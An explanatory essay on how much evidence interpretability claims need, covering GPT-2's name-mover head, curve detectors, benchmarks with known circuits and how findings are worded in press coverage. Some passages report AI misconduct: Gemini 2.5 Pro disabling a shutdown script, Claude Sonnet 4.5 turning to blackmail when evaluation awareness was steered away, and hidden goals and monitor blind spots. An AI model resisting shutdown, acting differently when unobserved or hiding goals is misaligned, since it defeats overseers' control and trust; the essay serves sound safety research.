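A correct prediction about a model's behaviour is good evidence for an interpretation, but researchers disagree about how many correct predictions a claim needs and what else should support it. In 2026, several groups proposed general standards for claims about what happens inside a model. A much-studied attention head in GPT-2 Small is a good test case for these standards.

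### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. For a feature that represents legal language, they would be:

1. Encoded: the activations help someone guess whether a text is legal.
2. Accessible: a decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear probe, recovers the feature to within a stated error.
3. Identified: researchers have recovered the feature's own direction from the activations.
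4. Substitutable: the model behaves as before when researchers replace its activations with a reconstruction built from the features.
5. Causally used: intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway that the researchers claim.
6. Mechanistically faithful: the account predicts the results of new experiments, both inside the model and in its output.

A claim can reach one level without reaching the levels below it or the next one up. An intervention can show that a feature matters (level 5) even if substituting a reconstruction of the whole layer would damage the model's behaviour, so that level 4 isn't met. A probe may read a feature accurately when several sets of directions fit the activations equally well, which gives level 2 without level 3. Listing every level a claim has reached is therefore more informative than naming only the highest.

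### Does head 9.9 move names?

Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this ability with a circuit of 26 attention heads. According to the paper, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and "name movers" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the three main name movers.

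Wang and colleagues found that the head attends mostly to "Mary" at the end of the sentence, and that the more it attends to a name, the more its output favours that name. They also used the weights to test whether the head copies names, by passing names through the part of the head that determines its output and checking whether each name came out among the five most favoured tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence about other people, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank.

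Finally, they tested the whole circuit by replacing the activity of every other head with its average over similar sentences. The 26 heads kept 87% of the original preference.

| Level | Evidence about head 9.9 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Its output favours the name it attends to. | Yes |
| Accessible | The model's own output weights can read the name from the head's output. | Yes, for the names tested |
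| Identified | Other heads do the same job, and the right unit may be a group of heads or a part of one. | Open |
| Substitutable | The circuit kept 87% of the preference in one test and much less in another. | Disputed, and tested only for the circuit |
| Causally used | Changing the head's direct contribution changes the preference. | Yes, on these sentences |
| Mechanistically faithful | The account correctly predicted that a second mention of "Mary" would confuse the model. | Partly, and for the circuit |

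The dispute in the fourth row concerns how to switch off the rest of the model. Replacing a head's activity with its average over many sentences removes information about particular names but keeps what the sentences have in common. Resampling instead inserts the head's activity from one other sentence, including information about that sentence's names, which is misleading in the new context. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of a website that grades interpretability claims, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit's score fell below 50% under resampling.

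The two figures measure different things. The 87% shows that the circuit works well when the rest of the model stays at typical values, and the lower figure shows that misleading signals from the rest disrupt it. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness score for a circuit should therefore say how the researchers switched off the rest of the model.

Necessity is also hard to test here. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name mover heads, the model's preference fell by only about 5% because backup heads did the copying instead, an effect known as self-repair.

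Neuroscientists have faced this problem too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced the region in both hemispheres, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, each side could maintain the plan and restore the other's activity. The equivalent experiment on GPT-2 would remove the name movers and their backups separately and then together.

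"Moves names" is also ambiguous. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* uses this head to illustrate three readings, based on the levels of analysis of the neuroscientist David Marr:

- The head's activity contributes causally to the answer. Ablation and an analysis of the weights can support this.
- The head carries out the copying step of an algorithm. This requires stating the algorithm and showing that swapping the head's activity between inputs has the effect that the algorithm predicts.
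- The head's function is to find and copy the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. This requires evidence from a wider range of prompts and, in the strictest version, from other model architectures.

Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the causal reading well and the algorithmic one in part. Requiring other architectures for the broadest reading seems too strict, since a head in GPT-2 Small could have this function even if no other model had a similar head. (The website also gives an example in which a swapping test contradicts the "name mover" label, but it cites no experiment, so the example is best read as an illustration.)

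Most of this evidence could also fit the label "word copier". The head may copy any word it attends to, and copy names here because the sentences require names. To test this, researchers could use prompts in which the right answer is a colour or a city. If the head copied those equally well, "word copier" would describe what the head does in general, and "name mover" would describe only what it does in this task. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that, on sentences of this kind, head 9.9 copies the name it attends to into the output, and that this contributes to the correct answer.

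### Can strong evidence make up for weak evidence?

Mechanistic Validity puts claims into five tiers. Each tier adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Tier | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could be false, with at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism affects the behaviour more than disrupting randomly chosen parts |
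| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can reproduce the behaviour, disrupting it hurts this behaviour much more than others, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears on new kinds of prompts or in another model size |
| Validated within scope | Every component has a known function, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and researchers have tested where the mechanism stops working |

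Two verdicts lie outside this order. A claim is "disconfirmed" if one of its predictions fails or its evidence turns out to be an artefact of the method. It is "underdetermined" if rival accounts fit the evidence equally well. For example, a circuit that fills in variable names in code documentation might track which variable belongs where, or it might copy from a fixed position. Prompts on which these accounts predict different answers could distinguish between them.

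A claim's tier can be no higher than its weakest kind of evidence allows. If five kinds of evidence would allow tiers 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, the claim is at tier 1, even though the average is 3.8. This rule makes sense when the other evidence depends on the weakest kind, as it does if the measurements are unreliable. It makes less sense for some other conditions, such as the tier 3 requirement to compare the main result with a published result on the same task and model. The first study of a task can't reach tier 3, however good its experiments are.

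The project places the circuit that contains head 9.9 at tier 2, which is debatable. Tier 3 requires a mechanism to reproduce the behaviour, but a single well-described ablation method is enough to show this, and the circuit's 87% under averaging seems to qualify. The circuit may fall short on other tier 3 conditions, such as whether removing it harms this task much more than others.

Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions instead of a ranking of claims. Researchers should ask which unit explains a behaviour, whether the model uses the information in that unit, what operation the unit performs, how it depends on other units, and what stays the same across conditions. At every step, they should also ask how far the answer depends on their measurements. The answers can lead them to reconsider their choice of unit. For instance, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on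 the same model, individual features may differ while the larger subspaces they occupy stay similar. A tier system would count the differing features against the claim, but Hu and colleagues would treat the result as a reason to restate the claim at the level of subspaces.

Another way to make a standard strict is to fix numbers in advance. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that had learned to check nested brackets. The explanation was a specification of the network with a documented role for each part, and it had to pass four tests:

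- The average difference between its output probabilities and the network's, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, had to be below 0.0001.
- The mean squared difference between its weights and the network's had to be below 0.001 after alignment.
- The predicted effects of patching individual parts had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.
- The predicted effects of ablating individual parts had to meet the same threshold.

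The explanation failed the output test, with a difference 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three tests, but those results provided almost no evidence that it was correct. McCann had built the specification from the network's weights, so the weights were bound to match it. The method for predicting the effects of patches and ablations was also mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured values, apart from small numerical errors.

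McCann acknowledges this and considers the comparison with other training runs the real test, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This clear failure helped lead to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks compute the same thing in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. A fixed threshold stops researchers from lowering it after they see the results, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a test that any explanation would pass. They could guard against this by also publishing the score that a deliberately wrong explanation receives.

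Mechanistic Validity rejects single scores for a whole claim because a figure like 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence supports. McCann's thresholds partly avoid this objection because they apply to four separate measurements. Still, thresholds that suit a tiny network may be impossible to meet in a large one, and there is no obvious way to decide how much to relax them.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. In one case it describes, a third study was needed to show that two contradictory explanations were each partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers could add replications, criticisms and negative results to published work at any time. Guidelines would develop from these discussions, and each claim would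 link to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

Such a record would have been useful for the name-moving circuit. It would have linked the 87% figure to the averaging method and, after the resampling result, flagged every later claim that relied on that figure. The plan's weakness is that it relies on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues concede that the platform would be less useful without active participation. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they suggest only minimal checks, such as testing on random examples, reporting failures, comparing with null models and confirming correlations through interventions.

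All five proposals distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses, and all except Lan and colleagues' emphasize predicting the results of specific experiments. They differ most on how to treat uneven evidence, such as that for head 9.9. Shi and colleagues would report the evidence at each level separately, while Mechanistic Validity would rate the whole claim no higher than its weakest part. Reporting each level separately seems more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a claim, because different uses depend on different levels.

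### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Long before these proposals, researchers made an unusually thorough case for a small group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, each at a particular orientation:

1. When they optimised an image to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the result contained curves.
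2. The photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation, and weaker activations went with less perfect curves.
3. The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded and the next neuron in the group took over.
5. The weights leading into the neurons contained a recognisable method for detecting curves.
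6. Later neurons used the output in features that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers set weights by hand to implement the same method, and the artificial neurons behaved much like the real ones.

Cammarata and colleagues developed the case for curve detectors in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021). The case is strong because its arguments could fail in different ways. The photographs alone might mislead, as BERT's top sentences did, because real curves appear with other things, such as wheels or faces. Artificial curves remove those other things. The weights show how the neurons produce their response, and the later neurons show how the network uses it.

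The case can also hold if one of its arguments fails. Hu and colleagues cite later work showing that optimised images can have compelling structure only loosely connected to what the network computes. That weakens the first argument, but the other six don't rely on optimised images.

The researchers' evidence supports the claim that curves are the main cause of strong activations in the neurons. It doesn't rule out every other function, because many small weights had no known purpose and the neurons might still respond to something rare.

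A case like this is harder to build for language models. A researcher can turn a curve by ten degrees and leave everything else unchanged, but can't make a sentence "10% more legal" without also changing its vocabulary, length or tone. Researchers can still examine a neuron's weights and the later neurons that use its output. An explanation of a legal-language neuron based only on the texts that activate it would leave out this evidence, which was decisive for curves.

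### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test the methods on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s processor. They treated its transistors as neurons and three video games as its behaviours.

Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong from starting but left the other two games working. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because each is part of a simple circuit that might, for example, add two numbers, and the games happen to rely on these circuits in different ways. They also found transistors whose activity was closely tied to the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although the transistors' function was not directly related to brightness.

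This result is a reason for caution about head 9.9 and the frameworks. A Donkey Kong transistor passes a test of necessity, and also a test of specificity if the other games are the only comparison. It would fail a test of sufficiency, because one transistor can't run a game. It would also fail a test that required researchers to state what it does and predict its output from its inputs.

A microprocessor is very different from a neural network, so a method could fail on one and work on the other. Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) tried to build something closer to a real language model in *InterpBench*. The tool Tracr can compile a written program into a transformer with a known circuit, but the weights are unrealistic. For InterpBench, the researchers instead trained transformers to follow a chosen circuit, with weights and activations that resemble those of ordinary models.

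During this training, the researchers swap the activity of a part between two inputs and reward the network if its output changes as the chosen circuit predicts. They also swap the activity of parts outside the circuit and penalise any effect on the output. Because the correct circuit is then known, it can be used to test methods for finding circuits. Suppose a known circuit has 10 parts, and a method reports 12 parts, of which 8 are correct. The method has found 80% of the circuit, and a third of its answers are wrong. Nobody can calculate these figures for the name-moving circuit in GPT-2, because the correct circuit there is unknown.

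All such benchmarks involve a trade-off. Researchers can't be sure that a model trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they had in mind. Forcing a model to use a particular algorithm removes that doubt, but may make the model easier to interpret than a natural one. For instance, penalising any influence from outside the circuit discourages backup heads like those that made GPT-2's name movers look dispensable.

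A method's failure on a known system is more informative than its success. If it can't find a circuit that researchers have deliberately kept separate, they have little reason to trust it on circuits that overlap with others. Success shows only that the method can work under favourable conditions.

### How strict should interpretability be?

Some researchers want interpretability to adopt stricter standards than the rest of machine learning. Someone developing an image classifier can be careless about statistics and still make progress, because a public benchmark will soon expose a bad idea. Interpretability has no such benchmark for whether an explanation is right. In these researchers' view, the field was enthusiastic about saliency maps, labelled neurons and sparse autoencoders before stronger tests revealed their problems, and it lost time correcting mistakes it could have caught earlier.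 They suggest borrowing methods from physics or neuroscience, though the microprocessor study is a reason to be cautious about neuroscience's methods.

Running a network shows what it does only on the inputs people think of trying. A model could behave well on every test and badly in a situation nobody tested, which is one of the main reasons safety researchers look inside models. This is why better explanations are worth the trouble, despite the more radical objection that anyone who wants to know what a network will do can run it.

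Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge research by its practical results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected with more advanced ones. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

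One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features, but it was unclear how much a small improvement in this measure mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. It concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that simpler methods usually work better once researchers know what they want to study.

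They also no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. They had predicted this correctly without examining the model's activations.

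A practical success can leave the interpretation open. Nanda and colleagues praise an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction they associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This usefully suggested that the original tests could not be taken at face value. But the result doesn't by itself show that reduced awareness caused the change, since steering can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. They note that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning evaluations but didn't lead to blackmail.

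The critical review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the practical approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that having a metric to improve crowds out understanding.

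Nanda and colleagues disagree with stricter critics less than it seems, because they count a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. If researchers claim that a model's refusals depend on one direction, both sides would want them to test whether removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. They would still disagree about studies of very small models. Nanda and colleagues expect a stronger justification for work on GPT-2 Small, because its quirks may not carry over to advanced models, whereas someone who wants a complete explanation would naturally start with a small model.

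### A lead, a monitor and a safety assurance

The right amount of evidence depends on what people will do with an interpretation and what a mistake would cost.

An interpretation offered only as a lead for further study needs the least evidence. Suppose a tool suggests 50 explanations for an odd behaviour, and five of them are right. Researchers who check them all will run ten checks for every discovery, which may be a good use of time if each check takes an hour. The observation need only be repeatable, and the claim precise enough to be refuted, as in the first tier of Mechanistic Validity. The researchers should also report how many places they searched, so that readers can judge how likely a chance pattern was. Requiring proof of a causal role at this stage would lead researchers to abandon some good ideas before testing them.

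A monitor has to detect a behaviour reliably, but its developers don't have to know exactly how the model produces it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Reading a model's output instead isn't a full solution, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

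A second monitor adds protection only when it catches incidents that the first one misses. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10 of 100 incidents, and one that reads activations misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about two. If the activation monitor's 20 misses include all ten of the text monitor's, it adds no protection. Developers should therefore test it on incidents that the existing monitors missed, and on ordinary traffic to check that it doesn't produce too many false alarms.

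Evidence about mechanism still helps developers predict when a monitor will stop working. If a monitor meant to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested actually detects prompts that look like exams, it will perform well until developers make their tests more realistic. It will then fail, and nobody will know why. Without a causal account, developers need to retest the monitor whenever the model or its typical inputs change.

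A safety assurance requires much more evidence, because it is usually a claim that something is absent. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability could help demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". For example, suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Their method finds such a goal half the time when there is one and raises a false alarm in 5% of models that have none. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a dangerous hidden goal falls only to about 5.5%.

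| Result | Probability of a hidden goal afterwards |
|---|---|
| The method reports a hidden goal | 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.045) = 53% |
| The method finds nothing | 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.855) = 5.5% |

A positive result raises the probability from 10% to 53%, which would justify a serious investigation. A negative result leaves it above 5%. If the method finds only 10% of hidden goals, a negative result lowers the probability only to 9.5%. If it finds 99% of them, a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

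Any assurance therefore depends on the detection rate, which is hard to know. Developers can estimate it by planting goals in models and asking investigators who don't know what was planted to find them. But planted goals have the same limitation as InterpBench's circuits, because a goal that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find. The estimate would be more convincing if it covered many kinds of goals and if some of the models had been trained to hide them.

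If an assurance relies on an explanation of the model's mechanism, that explanation should also meet something like Shi and colleagues' sixth level for every kind of input people will give the model. It would have to predict behaviour on new prompts, hold up under methods that make different assumptions, and account for the parts of the model it leaves out. Mechanistic Validity gives two examples of top-tier claims, both from toy models. One explains how a one-layer network does modular addition, and it covers every weight matrix but only that one arithmetic task.

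## How should researchers word a claim about a neuron?

Most people who rely on an interpretation never look at the experiments behind it. They read a label on a website, a line in an abstract or a headline, so their beliefs depend heavily on the wording. Joshi and colleagues found that a single verb, such as "encodes", can make a result sound stronger than it is. A claim can also mislead by omitting the assumptions it rests on.

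### An audit of causal claims

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state those assumptions. They chose ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of name movers, *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the studies by Makelov's and Huang's teams. One coder answered four questions about each paper.

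| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it name the grounds? | 2 made an explicit claim and 8 implied one. None named the grounds. |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | None had a section for them, 6 discussed them in part, and 4 did not state them. |
| Do the authors test an assumption? | None did so fully, 3 did in part, and 7 did not. |
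| Do they offer a validation metric, such as a faithfulness score, in place of assumptions? | 5 did, 3 did in part, and 2 did not. |

The two papers that kept metrics and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and neither found a paper with a section on assumptions. Under a strict rule for settling their disagreements, 19 of the papers used a metric in place of assumptions, and under a looser rule 26 did. By the strict count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think published warnings about illusions have made researchers who use patching more careful.

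The coders often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.26 for this question, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. For the other three questions it was between 0.43 and 0.56. Lin and Liu argue that the low figure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough for two readers to recognise them. But vague coding rules could explain it equally well, since the coders differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure.

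The second audit has a more serious weakness because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have found a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. Its result of zero out of 30 adds very little to the zero out of ten, for which the coder searched the main text. Ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the practice is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They also misdescribe at least one paper in their sample, calling *Towards Monosemanticity* a study of GPT-2 when it used a one-layer model. However, they released their evidence for each of the ten papers, so others can challenge the coding.

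### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric measures what changed when researchers intervened, but identifying a mechanism requires a reason to think that the change is evidence for that mechanism and not for another.

For example, ablating a neuron might make "hereinafter" less likely in a contract. The size of that drop in probability is a validation metric, but a bigger drop would not help rule out that the neuron tracks formality or that the ablation merely disrupted later layers.

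Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to state the assumptions behind the comparison, for instance that the people who joined would otherwise have earned the same as similar people who did not. Other economists can then argue about that assumption. For interpretability, Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
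2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

For the name-moving circuit, the list would include the assumption that patching doesn't activate normally dormant routes. Wang and colleagues themselves found backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Under this norm, they would have had to explain how much of their conclusion still holds given that finding.

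Lin and Liu exempt papers without causal language, which is their answer to researchers who may object that interpretability is engineering and not a causal science. But authors can easily avoid the requirements by replacing "causes" with "detects", and many readers will still infer a cause. Lin and Liu also concede that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to watch for it. Their fourth requirement is probably the best protection, since a sentence about what would refute a particular assumption is hard to copy from another paper.

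### Five descriptions of the legal-text neuron

The invented legal-text neuron fired on 120 of 200 legal texts and on 280 of 9,800 other texts. A researcher could describe the neuron in at least five ways.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Do the data allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "It was active on these texts." | The recorded activations | Yes |
| "It fires more often on legal texts than on others in this collection." | Counts for both kinds of text, including texts on which it is silent | Yes, 60% against 3% |
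| "It detects legal language." | Few misses and false alarms in several collections, and better predictions than rival labels give | No, 70% of its firings are on other texts |
| "It helps the model write legal wording." | Interventions that have the predicted effect, compared with the same change to other neurons | Not yet, because nobody has intervened |
| "It is how the model recognises legal language." | Evidence of what the neuron does with its input, and that the model has no other route | No, it is silent on 80 legal texts |

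The words "in this collection" limit the second description to the 10,000 texts studied. If the researcher drew those texts at random from a larger collection, the share of legal texts in the larger collection that activate the neuron would probably lie between 53% and 67%. In a different collection, such as one of court transcripts, the share could be almost anything.

People who see "detects" in the label will expect the text to be legal when the neuron is active, and for this neuron that would usually be wrong. The word is still defensible English, since a smoke detector detects smoke even if burnt toast sets it off, but anyone who keeps it should give the error rates next to it.

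The fourth description could be true even though the third is false, because a neuron that fires whenever someone rules on a dispute might still make "hereinafter" more likely in a contract.

Even without an intervention, the data count against the fifth description. If the model continues the other 80 legal texts in legal wording, it must be recognising them some other way. The neuron's inactivity can't be the signal, because the neuron is also inactive on nearly all non-legal texts. Even if it were active on every legal text and no others, that would not justify "is how", which rules out any other way of recognising legal text. "Is one of the ways" needs less evidence and is more likely to be true.

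### What a careful statement includes

A careful statement about this neuron might read as follows (the details are invented):

> In a random sample of English web pages, neuron 1,507 in layer 20 of Model M had an activation above zero on 60% of legal texts (120 of 200) and 3% of others (280 of 9,800). We noticed it while reading the top 20 examples for about 500 neurons. In a fresh sample, the label "rulings on disputes" predicted its weak and strong activations better than "legal language" did (F1 of 0.62 against 0.40), but a third of its activations don't fit the better label. We expected it to respond to wills, but it did not. We haven't tested its effect on the model's output. We would drop the label if "formal prose" predicted its activations as well in another sample.

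Readers need the number of neurons searched to judge how easily a label could fit one of them by luck. The fresh sample matters because the researchers thought of "rulings on disputes" by reading the first sample, so the new label was bound to fit that sample fairly well. Anyone who plans to rely on the label can learn from the failed prediction about wills that the label would mislead them on that kind of text. The researchers also say which result would make them drop the label, which makes it harder for them to explain that result away later.

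This is far too long for a website label. A shorter one could keep the two most useful numbers: "rulings on disputes; fires on 58% of them; 67% of firings fit".

Some researchers already report much of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that mentions of reward models by their natural language autoencoder (NLA) spiked halfway through training, and that they don't understand why. They admit that the prompt behind their warm start "deliberately leads the witness". To check the model that graded the NLA's descriptions, two of them graded 186 by hand and found 97% agreement. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda give both a good result and a poor one. The good one alone would have led readers to expect too much of the method. They found a single feature that steered GPT-2 XL towards anger better than an existing direction did, but for weddings, the sparse autoencoder's version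 of the direction was slightly worse than the original.

Researchers can also label a whole document as preliminary. Google DeepMind's team published the anger result among "snippets" that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". Anthropic's team asks readers of its informal updates to treat the results like those a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting. In one such update, published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers.

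Such labels are honest and let researchers share work early, but they are easily lost. The lab-meeting request is at the top of the page, so someone who follows a link to a single post will miss it. Cammarata's "working hypothesis" label also got separated from the 90% figure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also limit the claim itself, writing that the new tool works more reliably than earlier ones "across our evals". People who quote the claim are more likely to include a limit like that, because it is in the same sentence.

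### Words that carry a theory

Some words imply things that no experiment has tested. "Represents", for example, implies that the model can make a mistake. Suppose the legal-text neuron fires on a report of a referee's decision. A researcher who says that the neuron represents legal language has to treat this as an error by the model, but the same activation would count as correct if the researcher had said that it represents rulings on disputes. The researcher can therefore mistake evidence against the label for an error by the model.

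Saying that a model "knows" something suggests that it can use that information. Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer, but removing that information made little or no difference to its predictions. Saying "BERT knows where phrases end" would therefore overstate what the probes showed.

A belief normally works together with goals and other beliefs to guide behaviour in many situations. If Claude believes a conversation is a test, it should keep treating the conversation as a test when the subject changes, and stop when it gets good evidence that the user is real. A description that mentions a test at one token is not evidence of all this.

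The word "thoughts" suggests that the model thinks in sentences. NLA descriptions are written in sentences, but their form is weak evidence about Claude because the verbalizer learned to write short paragraphs with bold headings from the summaries in its warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that it kept this style throughout training.

### From the paper to the headlines

The research on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) shows how a claim can change as it reaches a wider audience. Anthropic published the paper with an announcement, *Turning Claude's thoughts into text*. News sites then covered both, in articles such as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude's Internal Thoughts as Text*. The paper, the announcement and the articles all describe the same finding, that the NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned a test when Claude's own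 output did not.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Results in the paper | "NLA-measured awareness" exceeds 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Abstract of the paper | Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated" |
| Anthropic's announcement | Claude "suspects it's being tested more often than it lets on" |
| Quantum Zeitgeist | Models "appeared to underreport the frequency of safety testing" |

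"NLA-measured awareness" is a defined measure. The claim first goes beyond that measure in the paper's own abstract, which describes a belief even though the paper calls the model's beliefs unobservable. The announcement's wording, that the models "believed they were being tested more often than they let on", adds a hint of concealment. Quantum Zeitgeist made a different claim, that the models had reported too few tests. It probably misread the announcement, since a reader can easily take "more often" to refer to the number of tests.

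A number also loses its meaning when a report leaves out how it was measured. According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of being evaluated when it works on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The announcement doesn't mention that this figure depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 descriptions per transcript. If every description had the same independent chance of mentioning a test, 10 descriptions per transcript would have given about 6%.

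The announcement also says that NLAs "succeeded" in the auditing test with the altered Haiku model. Auditors found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. That is a large improvement, but auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Here the announcement gives the figures straight away, so readers can judge whether "succeeded" is the right word.

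Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that the method's descriptions can be wrong, including about the model's internal reasoning, and says that researchers look for independent support before fully trusting them. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the commentator Dubach notes that Anthropic's accompanying video presents the work as "mind reading". He accepts that the method works but writes, in a summary of his argument, that the press release "skips three structural problems".

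A company's own announcement can be as loosely worded as journalists' coverage. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. It compares this to "access consciousness", which it defines purely by what the information does, and takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Anthropic's announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that when one of these patterns is active, Claude has the corresponding word "on its mind".

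The coverage varied a great deal:

- The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* added in its headline that the tool had "caught the model scheming".
- Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, put the last word in quotation marks and attributed the claim to the company.
- Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) told readers near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything.

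Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, reports that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. The researchers had defined their term in a book-length paper, but most people came across it somewhere else.

### The charge of reification

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) think the problem is more fundamental than careless publicity. In *Reify This*, they accuse interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a tangible thing.

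Weatherby and colleagues' main comparison is with IQ. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, a method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. They took the leading factor in test scores to be a real thing, general intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later objected that the method produces factors from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest testing this with data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

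A main component always exists, so finding one doesn't show that it corresponds to anything. If two measurements on a common scale have a correlation of *r*, their main component accounts for (1 + |*r*|)/2 of the total variance. That is 60% when the correlation is 0.2, and still 50% when there is no correlation.

Weatherby and colleagues regard the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis. In their view, researchers reify patterns in the activations as "features", then reify them again by asking a language model to name them. The names can be poor. In one case, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words". Weatherby and colleagues call Anthropic's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, a cherry-picked success.

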